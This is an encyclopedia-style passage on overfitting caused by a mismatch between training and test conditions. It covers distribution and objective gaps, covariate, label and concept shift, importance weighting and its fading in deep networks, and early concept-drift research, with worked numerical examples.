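# Overfitting caused by mismatch between training and test conditions

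## What a model is trained to do and what it is meant to do

In machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new cases. The familiar cause is that a finite set of examples contains chance patterns, which a flexible model learns along with the real ones. A mismatch between training and test conditions produces a similar failure by a different mechanism. Training improves one quantity, but people judge the model by another. The examples may come from the wrong mix of cases, the world may change after data collection, or the training score may leave out something that matters. Further training then improves the first quantity while the second stalls or gets worse, and more data of the same kind does not help.

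### Two averages

A model here is a function f that takes an input x (a photograph, a patient's record) and predicts a label y (the object in the photograph, the diagnosis). A loss function gives each prediction a number, which is lower for better predictions. Squared loss is the square of the difference between prediction and label. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Training adjusts the parameters of f, which are the numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss.

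Developers usually split their examples into three sets. They adjust the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose between candidates, such as a large model and a small one, or a long training run and a short one. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished model will do. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that a model too simple for its data does badly even on the training set, but an overfitted model does well there, so developers need held-out examples to detect overfitting.

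The basic recipe for training, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. ("Risk" is the statistician's word for average loss.) Write s for the loss that training uses, and suppose that n examples come from a population P, the training distribution. The training objective is then

T = the average of s(f(x), y) over the n training examples.

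What people want from the model is a different average. Write ℓ for the loss that matters and Q for the population of cases that the model meets in use, the test distribution. The intended objective is

J = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over all of Q.

Nothing guarantees that s is the same as ℓ, or that P is the same as Q. Statistical learning theory has traditionally assumed that P and Q are the same, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) object to the evaluation practices that go with this assumption. They want an evaluation to cover every training sample that could have been drawn, every population that could have generated it, and every population for which someone wants predictions.

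### Three gaps

Two intermediate averages connect J to T. Let K be the average of the training loss s over Q, and let M be the average of s over P. Then

J − T = (J − K) + (K − M) + (M − T).

K and M cancel, so the identity holds for any model. The only requirement is that the two losses share a scale, since otherwise J − K is meaningless.

J − K is the **objective gap**, which comes from changing the loss while keeping the cases the same. Language models are a large example. The first stage of their training rewards predicting text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that this objective differs from the one people usually have for a deployed assistant, which should answer helpfully, avoid misleading claims and refuse harmful requests.

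The difference K − M is the **distribution gap**, which arises because K and M apply the same loss to different populations. The difference M − T is the **sampling gap**. M and T use the same loss and the same population, but T covers only the n examples that were drawn, while M covers every example that could have been drawn.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses an identity of the same form to break down the difference between a model's scores on an old test set and a new one. The loss stays the same throughout, so there is no objective gap. The identity instead includes an "adaptivity gap", which is the amount by which the old test set overstates a model's performance because researchers tuned models against it.

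Ordinary overfitting is the sampling gap, which usually shrinks with more data from P. For a fixed model, the typical error of an average over n random examples falls in proportion to 1/√n. ERM picks its model after seeing the examples, which makes the gap larger, especially for a flexible model, but the gap still usually closes as n grows. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes an exception around the point where a neural network becomes just able to fit its training set, where a larger training set gives a worse network. The other two gaps depend on n only through the trained model. Doubling a data set from the wrong population gives a better estimate of the average over that population, not over the population the model is meant for.

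In each of the three cases, training covers only some of the examples, some of the populations, or some of the criteria that make up the intended loss.

Each gap can be negative, and the gaps can cancel, so a small total proves little. For example, if a two-class classifier's training loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the right class, every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the training loss is never below the error rate and the objective gap is never positive. A gap does harm when it varies between models so much that the candidate with the lower training loss has the higher intended loss. If J exceeded T by the same amount for every candidate model, the model with the lowest T would also have the lowest J, and ERM would work perfectly however large the gap.

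### How populations differ

A population of labelled cases amounts to a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each pairing of input and label. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input, and p(x | y) the reverse. Write q for the same quantities under Q. The standard names for shifts, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out in this way, depend on which factor changes.

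In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), while p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. If most of the training recordings came from elderly hospital patients and people of all ages then use the app, the distribution of coughs changes, but any particular cough indicates the disease as strongly as before.

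In label shift, p(y) becomes q(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of infected users from 2 to 20 per cent, but infected people sound the same as before. If a rasp occurs in 90 per cent of infected people and 10 per cent of everyone else, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a user with the rasp has the disease is about 16 per cent before the epidemic and 69 per cent during it. The right answer for a given input therefore changes under label shift, but anyone who knows the new class frequencies can calculate the change.

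In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes between training and test, from p(y | x) to q(y | x), and counting how often each class occurs does not correct for it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so a translation system might need to produce different outputs for the same input in different places. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also undergo concept shift.

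The related term "concept drift" is used inconsistently. In his lecture notes at Carnegie Mellon University, Cosma Shalizi uses it narrowly, for a change in p(y | x) with p(x) constant, or in p(x | y) with p(y) constant. He traces the name to early work in artificial intelligence on learning "concepts" such as *circle* or *triangle*, where mastering a concept meant correctly identifying which instances fall under it. Much of the literature on data streams applies the term to any change in the joint distribution over time, including covariate shift. From here on, concept shift means that the relation of label to input differs between P and Q, whether or not the distribution of inputs also differs, and concept drift means such a change over time.

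A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Some spurious features are accidents of a small sample. The textbook section *Overfitting* warns of these correlations, which appear in the training data but not in the problem domain as a whole, and more examples from P will remove them. Other spurious features hold throughout P. If a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, the traces that the machine leaves on an image predict illness in every sample from that hospital, however large. The same traces don't predict illness at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also distinguishes overfitting from a failure that persists however much data is added from the same distribution. The remedies it allows are a change of training environments or an explicit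 invariance constraint, which requires the model to rely on relations that hold across environments.

### Two groups and one number

A small example shows how a distribution gap arises. Everyone in group A has y = 0, and everyone in group B has y = 10. The model must predict the same constant c for everyone, and squared loss is both the training loss and the loss that matters.

In the training population 90 per cent of people belong to A. The average loss is

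0.9 c² + 0.1 (10 − c)²,

which is lowest at c = 1, the mean label, where it equals 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. In use, the groups are equally common. The same constant now costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 81 = 41. The best constant for this population would have been 5, at a cost of 25.

Suppose that training starts at c = 10 and moves c step by step in whatever direction lowers the training loss:

| c | Loss on the 90/10 training mix | Loss on the 50/50 test mix |
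|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 50 |
| 7 | 45 | 29 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 13 | 29 |
| 1 | 9 | 41 |

Both losses fall as c decreases to 5. After that, the training loss keeps falling, but the test loss climbs most of the way back to its starting value. When training starts at c = 0 instead, the test loss falls from 50 to 41 and stays there. Whether the intended objective stalls or gets worse can therefore depend on where training starts.

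More data from the training mix makes the bad result more consistent. With 100 random training examples, the best constant is typically within about 0.3 of 1, and with 10,000 it is typically within about 0.03. As the sampling gap shrinks toward zero, the loss settles at 41.

The distribution gap here is 41 − 9 = 32, which equals the change in B's share (0.4) times the difference between the two groups' losses (81 − 1 = 80). *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* proves a more general result for training data that mix different regimes, one of them a crisis. The extra loss in deployment depends on how much the mix has changed and how distinguishable the regimes are to the class of models in use. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so the penalty is not merely the result of a loose upper bound.

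A cruder limit depends only on the distance between the populations. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) restates a lemma that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the distribution gap is at most this distance, and the model that is best on the training population is worse on Q than the best available model by at most twice this distance. In the example, dividing all losses by 100 puts them on the required scale. The distance is 0.4, so the gap can be at most 0.4 and the excess over the best constant at most 0.8. The actual values are 0.32 and 0.16. The bounds hold but are not very tight, which is typical of bounds that ignore the model's behavior.

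If the model can see which group a person belongs to, it can predict 0 for A and 10 for B, with zero loss on the training mix, the test mix or any other. The training and test populations still differ as much as before, but the group proportions no longer matter because the model doesn't have to trade one group against the other. A developer who cannot supply the group could still move c to 5 by reweighting the training data, counting each B example nine times.

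The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. If the group is among them, the change from 90/10 to 50/50 is a covariate shift, because the inputs change in frequency but each still determines its label. If the group is removed and the remaining inputs are unrelated to it, such as the day of the week, the probability that y = 10 given the input rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The relation between input and label has then changed, even though nobody in either group has changed. A relation that appears unstable is often stable once a missing variable is included.

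The same two groups also produce an objective gap when the mix stays 90/10 in both training and use but the loss that matters is the absolute error, |c − y|. The average absolute error is 1 + 0.8c, which is lowest at c = 0. Training on squared loss still settles at c = 1, where the average absolute error is 1.8 instead of the possible 1. There is no shift between training and use, and more training examples would not close the gap.

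### What counts as overfitting

Whether losses like these deserve the name "overfitting" is a matter of dispute, and the answer affects which remedies people reach for.

The textbook definition of overfitting excludes errors caused by a mismatch between training and test conditions. IEEE's *Overfitting* defines the term as poor performance on new data from the same distribution, by a model that has absorbed noise and accidental structure from its sample, so only the sampling gap qualifies. This narrow definition is practical because it isolates one cause, with remedies that suit it, such as more examples or a less flexible model. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error*, also separates the two problems. It suggests that when data come from one setting and predictions concern another, modelling the difference between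 the settings may matter more than overfitting does.

The philosophical abstract *What is overfitting?* separates two ideas in the textbook sense of the term, the gap between training and test error and the claim that a simpler model would have generalised better. People who hold both ideas find it paradoxical that a large neural network can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, but those who hold only the first need not be puzzled. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) disputes the second idea. He argues that bias (roughly, error from patterns that the model cannot represent) and variance (its sensitivity to which training examples it got) are well defined for squared loss, but that no law makes one rise when the other falls. He calls it "terrible advice" to teach that a model which fits its training data perfectly will not generalise.

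In a 2023 blog post, Recht divides overfitting into three kinds. Statistical overfitting comes from the finite size of a sample. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too often, so that the selected model suits those examples and does worse on a fresh sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting comes from a difference between the new data and the data used to build the model, and is another name for the distribution gap.

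He separates the kinds because they differ greatly in size. In their work on new test sets, Recht and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy mainly to the distribution gap and hardly at all to adaptivity. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the textbook that Recht wrote with Moritz Hardt, offers two partial explanations for why adaptivity did so little harm. Competing models make similar predictions, so trying another one is less of a new test than it seems. Researchers also publish only clear improvements on the previous best, which filters out many lucky flukes. On a test set of a hundred examples, though, picking the best of a couple of dozen models does tend to overstate the winner's accuracy by a percentage point or two. Changes of context can do more harm. The forum thread *overfitting to theories of overfitting* quotes his examples of radiology models that fail when someone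 changes the X-ray machine and sepsis models that fail in a different hospital.

In a November 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described a general form of this mismatch, in which training improves a proxy loss on a proxy data set. For example, a researcher who wants a model to label test images accurately trains it to reduce a smoother loss on other images. The loss replaces accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and gives gradient methods no slope to follow, and the other images are needed because training on the test images would be cheating. At first, performance on the goal improves too, because the proxy and the goal are similar. Once training has exploited the useful part of that similarity, performance on the goal stops improving, and with continued optimisation it often gets much worse.

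Sohl-Dickstein connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation from monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, and calls the final decline the law's strong version. He puts everything under one heading because remedies such as stopping early and penalising extreme solutions may carry over from machine learning to other fields. To illustrate why the decline happens, he fits ten points with models of three sizes. A model with four parameters has too few to hit every point and gives a smooth approximation. One with ten parameters can pass through every point, but only by swinging wildly in between. One with ten thousand can pass through all of them smoothly. In a footnote, however, he says that overfitting strictly means that the proxy comes to look better than the goal, and that an absolute decline in the goal is a separate effect that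 needs its own name.

New senses of "overfitting" keep appearing. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) coins "context overfitting" for language models that learn a task from worked examples in the prompt. If a developer chooses those examples using the same data she later uses to evaluate the prompt, the prompt will look better than it is. Despite the name, this is a case of Recht's adaptive overfitting, not his contextual overfitting.

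Sohl-Dickstein's account describes the shape of the failure best, since the table above shows the curve he describes with no sampling noise. But it is too coarse to guide remedies, because more examples close only the sampling gap, not the distribution gap or the objective gap. Below, "ordinary overfitting" means the sampling gap. "Overfitting caused by mismatch" means that the training objective keeps improving while the intended objective stalls or gets worse because of the distribution gap or the objective gap. A validation set from the same source as the training set will detect only ordinary overfitting.

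## Training on an unrepresentative part of the population

Economists ran into this problem early with wage data, which cover only people with jobs, while an economist may want to know what any woman with a given education could earn. The encyclopedia article *Selection Bias* first notes that if every woman tossed a coin to decide whether to work, the workers would be a random sample of all women. In reality, the decision depends partly on the wage offered. Suppose that, among women with the same schooling, half could earn 10 dollars an hour and half could earn 20, and that none would take a job for less than 15. Every wage in the data would then be 20, however large the survey, while the average these women could earn is 15.

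*Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as a missing-variable problem. Write the wage as y = bx + u, where x is schooling and u is everything else that affects pay. Among workers, the average wage at schooling x is bx plus the average of u for workers with that schooling. The second term can change with x, and a regression that omits it then mixes its effect into the estimate of b.

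In Heckman's two-stage remedy, the analyst first uses data on workers and non-workers to estimate how likely each person is to work, and calculates the missing average of u from that. She then adds the result to the regression as another input. The calculation depends on an assumption about how u is distributed. The working-paper version of Heckman's article gives results for normally distributed errors and applies the method to women's labour supply.

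In the terms used here, the people who enter the sample make up P and the whole population is Q. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × (chance of selection given x and y) / (chance of selection given x).

If selection depends only on x, the two chances are equal, so the relation of label to input is the same in P and Q, and the shift is a covariate shift. In the wage example, selection depends on the wage even among women with the same schooling, so the relation differs between P and Q, which is concept shift. Reweighting the sample by schooling would not help, because low wages are missing at every level of schooling.

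### The blood test

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that some of the textbook's authors once advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy older men were much harder to recruit, so it asked students on a university campus to donate blood as the healthy comparison group. It then asked for help building a classifier.

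The advisers replied that near-perfect accuracy would be easy to get but misleading. The students differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, physical activity, diet and alcohol consumption. A classifier could use any of these differences to separate the two groups without learning anything about the disease.

Holding out a random fifth of the company's samples would not have exposed the mistake, because the sick people in that fifth would still have been older men and the healthy ones students. The shortcut would have worked as well there as on the training set, so the sampling gap would have been close to zero. In use, though, nearly everyone taking the test would be an older man. If 5 per cent of them had the disease, a classifier that had learned to call older men sick would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

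The textbook describes this as extreme covariate shift that conventional methods were unlikely to correct. The selection formula shows why, since a healthy older man had no chance of entering the sample. The term "covariate shift" also fits only loosely, because it requires a given blood profile to carry the same risk of disease in both populations. That would be true only if the blood profile completely determined the diagnosis. Otherwise, a profile typical of older men belongs only to patients in the training data but mostly to healthy men when the classifier is used.

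### When covariate shift does harm

Covariate shift alone does not necessarily harm a model's predictions. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the harm depends on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and label.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument that this mismatch can be harmless when the model is correctly specified. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label, the expected loss at any single input is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. A correctly specified model can do this at every input with one setting of its parameters. Changing the mix of inputs changes how much each input counts, but the same setting remains best. A model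 trained on enough data from P to determine its parameters therefore also does well on Q.

A misspecified model has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. Suppose y = x² exactly and the model is a straight line. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6, with an average squared error of about 0.006. On inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same line has an average squared error of about 1.34, while the line 3x − 13/6 has an error of only about 0.006. A quadratic model would recover x² from either range.

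### Weighting the examples

The standard repair is to count each training example by its importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). For inputs that take separate values, the average loss over Q is the sum over x of q(x) L(x), where L(x) is the model's expected loss at x. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] L(x).

The right-hand side is the average over P of the weighted loss. L(x) is the same on both sides because covariate shift does not change how labels depend on inputs. A developer can therefore use examples from P to estimate the loss on Q, and train a model to minimise that estimate. The same weights correct a validation score, which otherwise favours the candidate model that does best on P.

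In the two-group example, where the training mix was 90/10 and the mix in use is 50/50, a person from group A gets the weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and a person from B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted training loss is

0.9 × 5/9 × c² + 0.1 × 5 × (10 − c)² = 0.5c² + 0.5(10 − c)²,

which is exactly the loss in use. Its minimum is at c = 5 instead of c = 1. The developer needs to know each person's group to set the weights, but the model does not.

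Shimodaira proved that for a misspecified model these weights are the best choice as the sample grows. For a correctly specified model, equal weights are best in the same limit, because there is no bias to remove and uneven weights only add noise. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie between these two, and he proposed choosing them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

### The cost in data

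The noise comes from relying on a few heavily weighted examples. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

With 1,000 examples in the two-group case, 900 have weight 5/9 and 100 have weight 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. If a quantity has the same variance in both groups, its weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 360 examples. If only 1 per cent of the training data came from B, the effective sample size would be about 40.

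Developers can buy back some precision by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1:

| Power | Weight of a B example relative to an A example | Best constant | Loss on the 50/50 mix | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 41 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 31.25 | 800 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 25 | 360 |

The compromise in the middle row removes more than half of the avoidable loss and reduces the effective sample size by a fifth. Another compromise is to cap the weights, as Dive into Deep Learning recommends. Kanamori and Shimodaira discuss the same trade-off in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Full weighting removes the bias in the limit of infinite data but tends to have a larger variance on finite samples, and they give a criterion for choosing how strongly to weight.

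No choice of power helps where P has no examples, because q(x)/p(x) is infinite there and the training set has no example to weight. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on benchmarks but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the image, because the training set contained no such images.

The usual diagnostics can miss a group that is absent from the training data. Suppose the two-group training data contain nobody from B. Every A example gets the weight 0.5, and the effective sample size is still 1,000 because equal weights cancel out in its formula. The model predicts 0 for everyone and has a loss of 50 in use. The average weight can reveal the problem, unless the developer has rescaled the weights to average 1. True weights average 1 over P when P covers all of Q, but here they average 0.5 because half of Q is missing.

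### Getting the weights from a classifier

In most applications nobody knows p(x) or q(x), and estimating either for images or medical records is very hard. Weighting needs only their ratio, which an ordinary classifier can estimate. In the procedure described in Dive into Deep Learning, the developer collects unlabelled inputs from the test population, mixes them with an equal number of training inputs, and trains a logistic regression to predict each input's source. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the probability it gives to "test" is q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so the odds are q(x)/p(x), which is the importance weight. An input with a 50 per cent chance of coming from the test set gets a weight of 1, and one with an 80 per cent chance gets a weight of 4. In the two-group case, the probabilities are about 36 per cent for A and 83 per cent for B, which give the same weights as before,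 5/9 and 5.

The same classifier can be used to test for shift. If its accuracy on held-out inputs is no better than chance, it has found no difference between the populations. In the two-group case, the best rule labels A as "training" and B as "test", and is right 70 per cent of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy on an equal mix of training and test inputs is one half plus half the total variation distance, which is 0.4 here. A real classifier may be less accurate than that, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance. High accuracy demonstrates a shift, but accuracy near 50 per cent may just mean that the classifier was too weak. The test inputs that it identifies with near certainty are also worth examining, since they may lie where there is little or no training data.

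The classifier is blind to labels. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which the images stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". No method that looks only at inputs can tell this apart from no change at all. (Under label shift the inputs do carry usable information, and a different correction applies.)

Weighting also corrects for differences that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose two brands of tube held the blood samples, split 90/10 in the training data and 50/50 in the test data. Weighting would cut the effective sample to 36 per cent of its nominal size, for no benefit. With ten independent properties of this kind, the fraction would be 0.36 to the tenth power, or about 4 examples in 100,000. Photographs and hospital records from different sources differ in far more than ten irrelevant ways.

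Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, address this by weighting in a smaller space. Their method uses the labelled training data to learn a short summary of each input that keeps what matters for the label. It then estimates the density ratio between summaries and trains a weighted predictor on them. If the summary keeps everything relevant, their error bound improves from roughly n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where p is the number of input dimensions, d is the number of summary dimensions, and β measures how smooth the functions being estimated are. With β = 1, p = 20 and d = 2, halving the first bound takes about four million times as much data, while halving the second takes 16 times as much. These are upper bounds, so actual errors may differ less.

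In experiments on six data sets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants. Its weakness is that the summary comes from labels in P, so it can drop a feature that matters mainly in Q. The relation between summary and label then differs between the populations, and the weights no longer correct for the shift. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this loss in their general bound.

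### Why the weights fade in deep networks

Weighting became a standard technique in deep learning too, although the argument for it assumed a misspecified model and a large neural network can fit almost any training set. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether it still had an effect. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. They tried 17 weightings with nine random starts each, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

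Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs labelled more images as dogs, as expected. By the end, the share of test images labelled "dog" had no clear relation to the weights. Without regularisation (a penalty or other device that limits the fit), the networks reached 80 to 85 per cent accuracy whatever the weighting. Changing the relative weight 65,000-fold affected the predictions about as little as changing the random seed. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random start. The comparison is not quite even, because the first figure uses majority votes over nine starts, which removes some random disagreement.

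The pattern also held for BERT, a language model, when it was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, while practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Earlier work had stopped training while the weights still mattered, which helps explain why it reported success with weighting.

Byrd and Lipton took their explanation from a 2017 proof by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers. Such a classifier gives each input a score, positive for one class and negative for the other. If it can separate the training examples completely, scaling up every score always lowers the usual cross-entropy loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum and training keeps increasing the size of the scores. The loss on each example shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so the examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost all of the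 remaining loss. The boundary converges on the max-margin separator, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. That separator depends only on where the examples are, so giving some of them more weight in the loss does not change it.

Two examples are enough to see the weight wash out. Put a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1, let the score be s(x − b), and give the positive example the weight w. Once the scores are large, the total loss is close to

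w e^(−s(1 − b)) + e^(−s(1 + b)),

which for a given s is lowest at b = −ln(w)/(2s). With w = 256 and s = 5, the boundary sits at about −0.55, more than halfway from the midpoint to the negative example. At s = 50 it sits at about −0.055. The weight amounts to a fixed offset in the score, and the offset becomes negligible as the scores grow.

The proof covers only linear models, so the support for ordinary networks was at first experimental. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in deep models. The experiments are also narrower than their reputation suggests, because they weighted classes rather than inputs, and the training classes in the main experiment were already balanced. A more practical experiment used a training set with too few examples of one class, and the weights failed to correct the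 balance of predictions there too.

### What restores the effect

The formula for b suggests some remedies. An L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters, stops s from growing and so preserves part of the offset. Byrd and Lipton found this in their networks, but found no such effect from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not penalise large parameters. The L2 result concerned them because the strength of the correction then depends on both the penalty and the weights, and there was no principled way to set the two together. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of the effect, but they could not explain why.

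Early stopping works by ending training before s becomes large. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies this early period by training a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits from each other by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had improved on all of these distinctions by step 70. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, and the weights change only the order and speed of learning. The digit results were measured on training data in a tiny experiment, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring the benefit.

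A different loss can make the correction permanent. Dividing the positive example's score by 3 inside the exponential makes the correction grow with the scores, so the two terms balance near b = −0.5 however large s becomes. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) reviews losses that adjust the margin this way, including the vector scaling loss and a cost-sensitive support vector machine.

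Discarding examples from the common class also works. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it shifted the predictions when weighting did not, because it changes which points constrain the boundary. But cutting group A down to the size of group B would leave 200 of the 1,000 examples, fewer than the effective sample size of 360 under weighting.

Stromberg and colleagues also studied a middle case that is common in practice. A developer takes a large trained network and retrains only its last layer on a modest new sample, which that layer usually cannot separate perfectly. Weights still work there, but the textbook value is too small. Let r be the ratio of common to rare examples, π the share of rare ones, and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. For squared loss and normally distributed data, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

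r + (r − 1) δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives a weight of 7, compared with the usual r = 4. As the sample grows, δ goes to zero and the weight returns to r. Once δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors. Using photographs of celebrities, 21 per cent of whom had straight hair, Stromberg and colleagues also found that the rare class needed more extra weight when there were fewer examples for retraining.

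There is still little evidence on covariate shift itself. Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment on a smaller scale and found that the weights lost their effect by about epoch 230. They also tested whether weighting helped a network tell animals from vehicles after the ratio of cats to dogs, or of cars to trucks, had changed. Weighting made no difference, but this result doesn't show whether weighting can help, because every network, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50.3 per cent, which is close to chance.

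For a deep network that will train until it fits every example, a margin-adjusting loss or a resampled training set is safer. Plain weights remain reasonable for small models and for last-layer retraining. They can also help when training stops early, but their effect then depends on when it stops, and the developer needs data resembling Q to choose that point.

### Whether a matching sample is always best

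A sample from P is sometimes more useful than the sample from Q that all of these corrections are meant to approximate. Suppose that y = θx plus random noise of variance σ², and that every case in use has x = 1. Measuring n cases at x = 1 gives an estimate of θ with variance σ²/n. Measuring n cases at x = 3 reduces the variance to σ²/(9n), because the noise is smaller relative to the signal. The n cases at x = 3 therefore estimate θ as precisely as 9n cases at x = 1 would, provided that the relation is a straight line through zero.

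Mismatch is riskier when the model is wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) studies experimenters who choose their own training inputs. In its bound, the largest value of q(x)/p(x) multiplies the error from misspecification. But inputs that pull the fitted model against its built-in bias offset some of the harm. In the paper's experiments, a selection rule that accounted for this effect did better than rules that favored only informative inputs, representative inputs, or both.

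In these cases, a training sample drawn from the test distribution is at worst inefficient, but Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that it can be useless. The proof concerns Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. The learner knows which family the function comes from and sees correctly labelled examples. It must reach any required error rate using a number of examples and an amount of computing time that grow only polynomially with n and the required precision. The learner may use the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution, so the result is not due to a poor choice of algorithm.

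The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Much of cryptography relies on this unproven assumption. If it holds, there is a family of functions and a test distribution Q such that an efficient learner can succeed when trained on examples from some other distribution P, but no efficient learner can succeed when trained on examples from Q. A second theorem shows that the result still holds when both distributions must be efficient to sample from.

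In the construction behind the second theorem, each function in the family has a secret key of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without it, the outputs look random, and an efficient learner can predict them little better than chance, even from a large set of random examples. Pérez-Guijarro then changes the function on just n inputs so that their labels spell out the key. If P consists of those n inputs, a learner can read the key from its examples and compute the function everywhere. Under Q, where examples are drawn evenly from all 2ⁿ inputs, the learner will almost never see one of those n. For n = 100, it takes about 520 examples from P on average to reveal the whole key, while the chance that a given example from Q reveals any part of it is about 8 in 10²⁹.

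The limit on computing time is essential. The family has at most 2ⁿ functions, so a learner with unlimited time could find a good approximation from a polynomial number of examples from Q. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural problems have this property.

The theorem does not show that a badly collected sample is good enough. Somebody designed the helpful P with full knowledge of the family of functions, and the relation between input and label never changes. Importance weighting would not help in this example either, since P leaves out almost everything in Q. The learner succeeds only because it uses a known rule by which the answers on a hundred inputs determine all the others. The blood-test company had no such rule connecting students with healthy older men.

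## Concept drift: when the relation being learned changes over time

Importance weighting works only if the correct answer for a given input is the same in training and in use. Over a long deployment this often stops being true, because diseases, prices and fraudsters' methods change. A model trained on old cases keeps predicting from a relation that no longer holds, and training it on more old cases does not correct it.

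Researchers in the 1980s treated concept drift as a question about noise. When a learned rule fails on a new example, the learner should ignore the example if it is a fluke but must replace the rule if it is out of date. In *Beyond Incremental Processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) presented STAGGER, a program designed to distinguish these cases, and tested it on problems ranging from animal-learning tasks to chess endgames. STAGGER stores a set of weighted descriptions of a concept, such as "small and red". One process adjusts the weights and another creates new descriptions, as Schlimmer and Granger (1986) explain in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*.

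Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat developed the idea in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996). A hidden context is an unrecorded circumstance, such as the season, that alters the relation between input and label. Their programs learned from a window of recent examples and adjusted its size according to how well they were currently predicting. They also stored old concept descriptions to reuse if an earlier context returned.

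### How a relation changes

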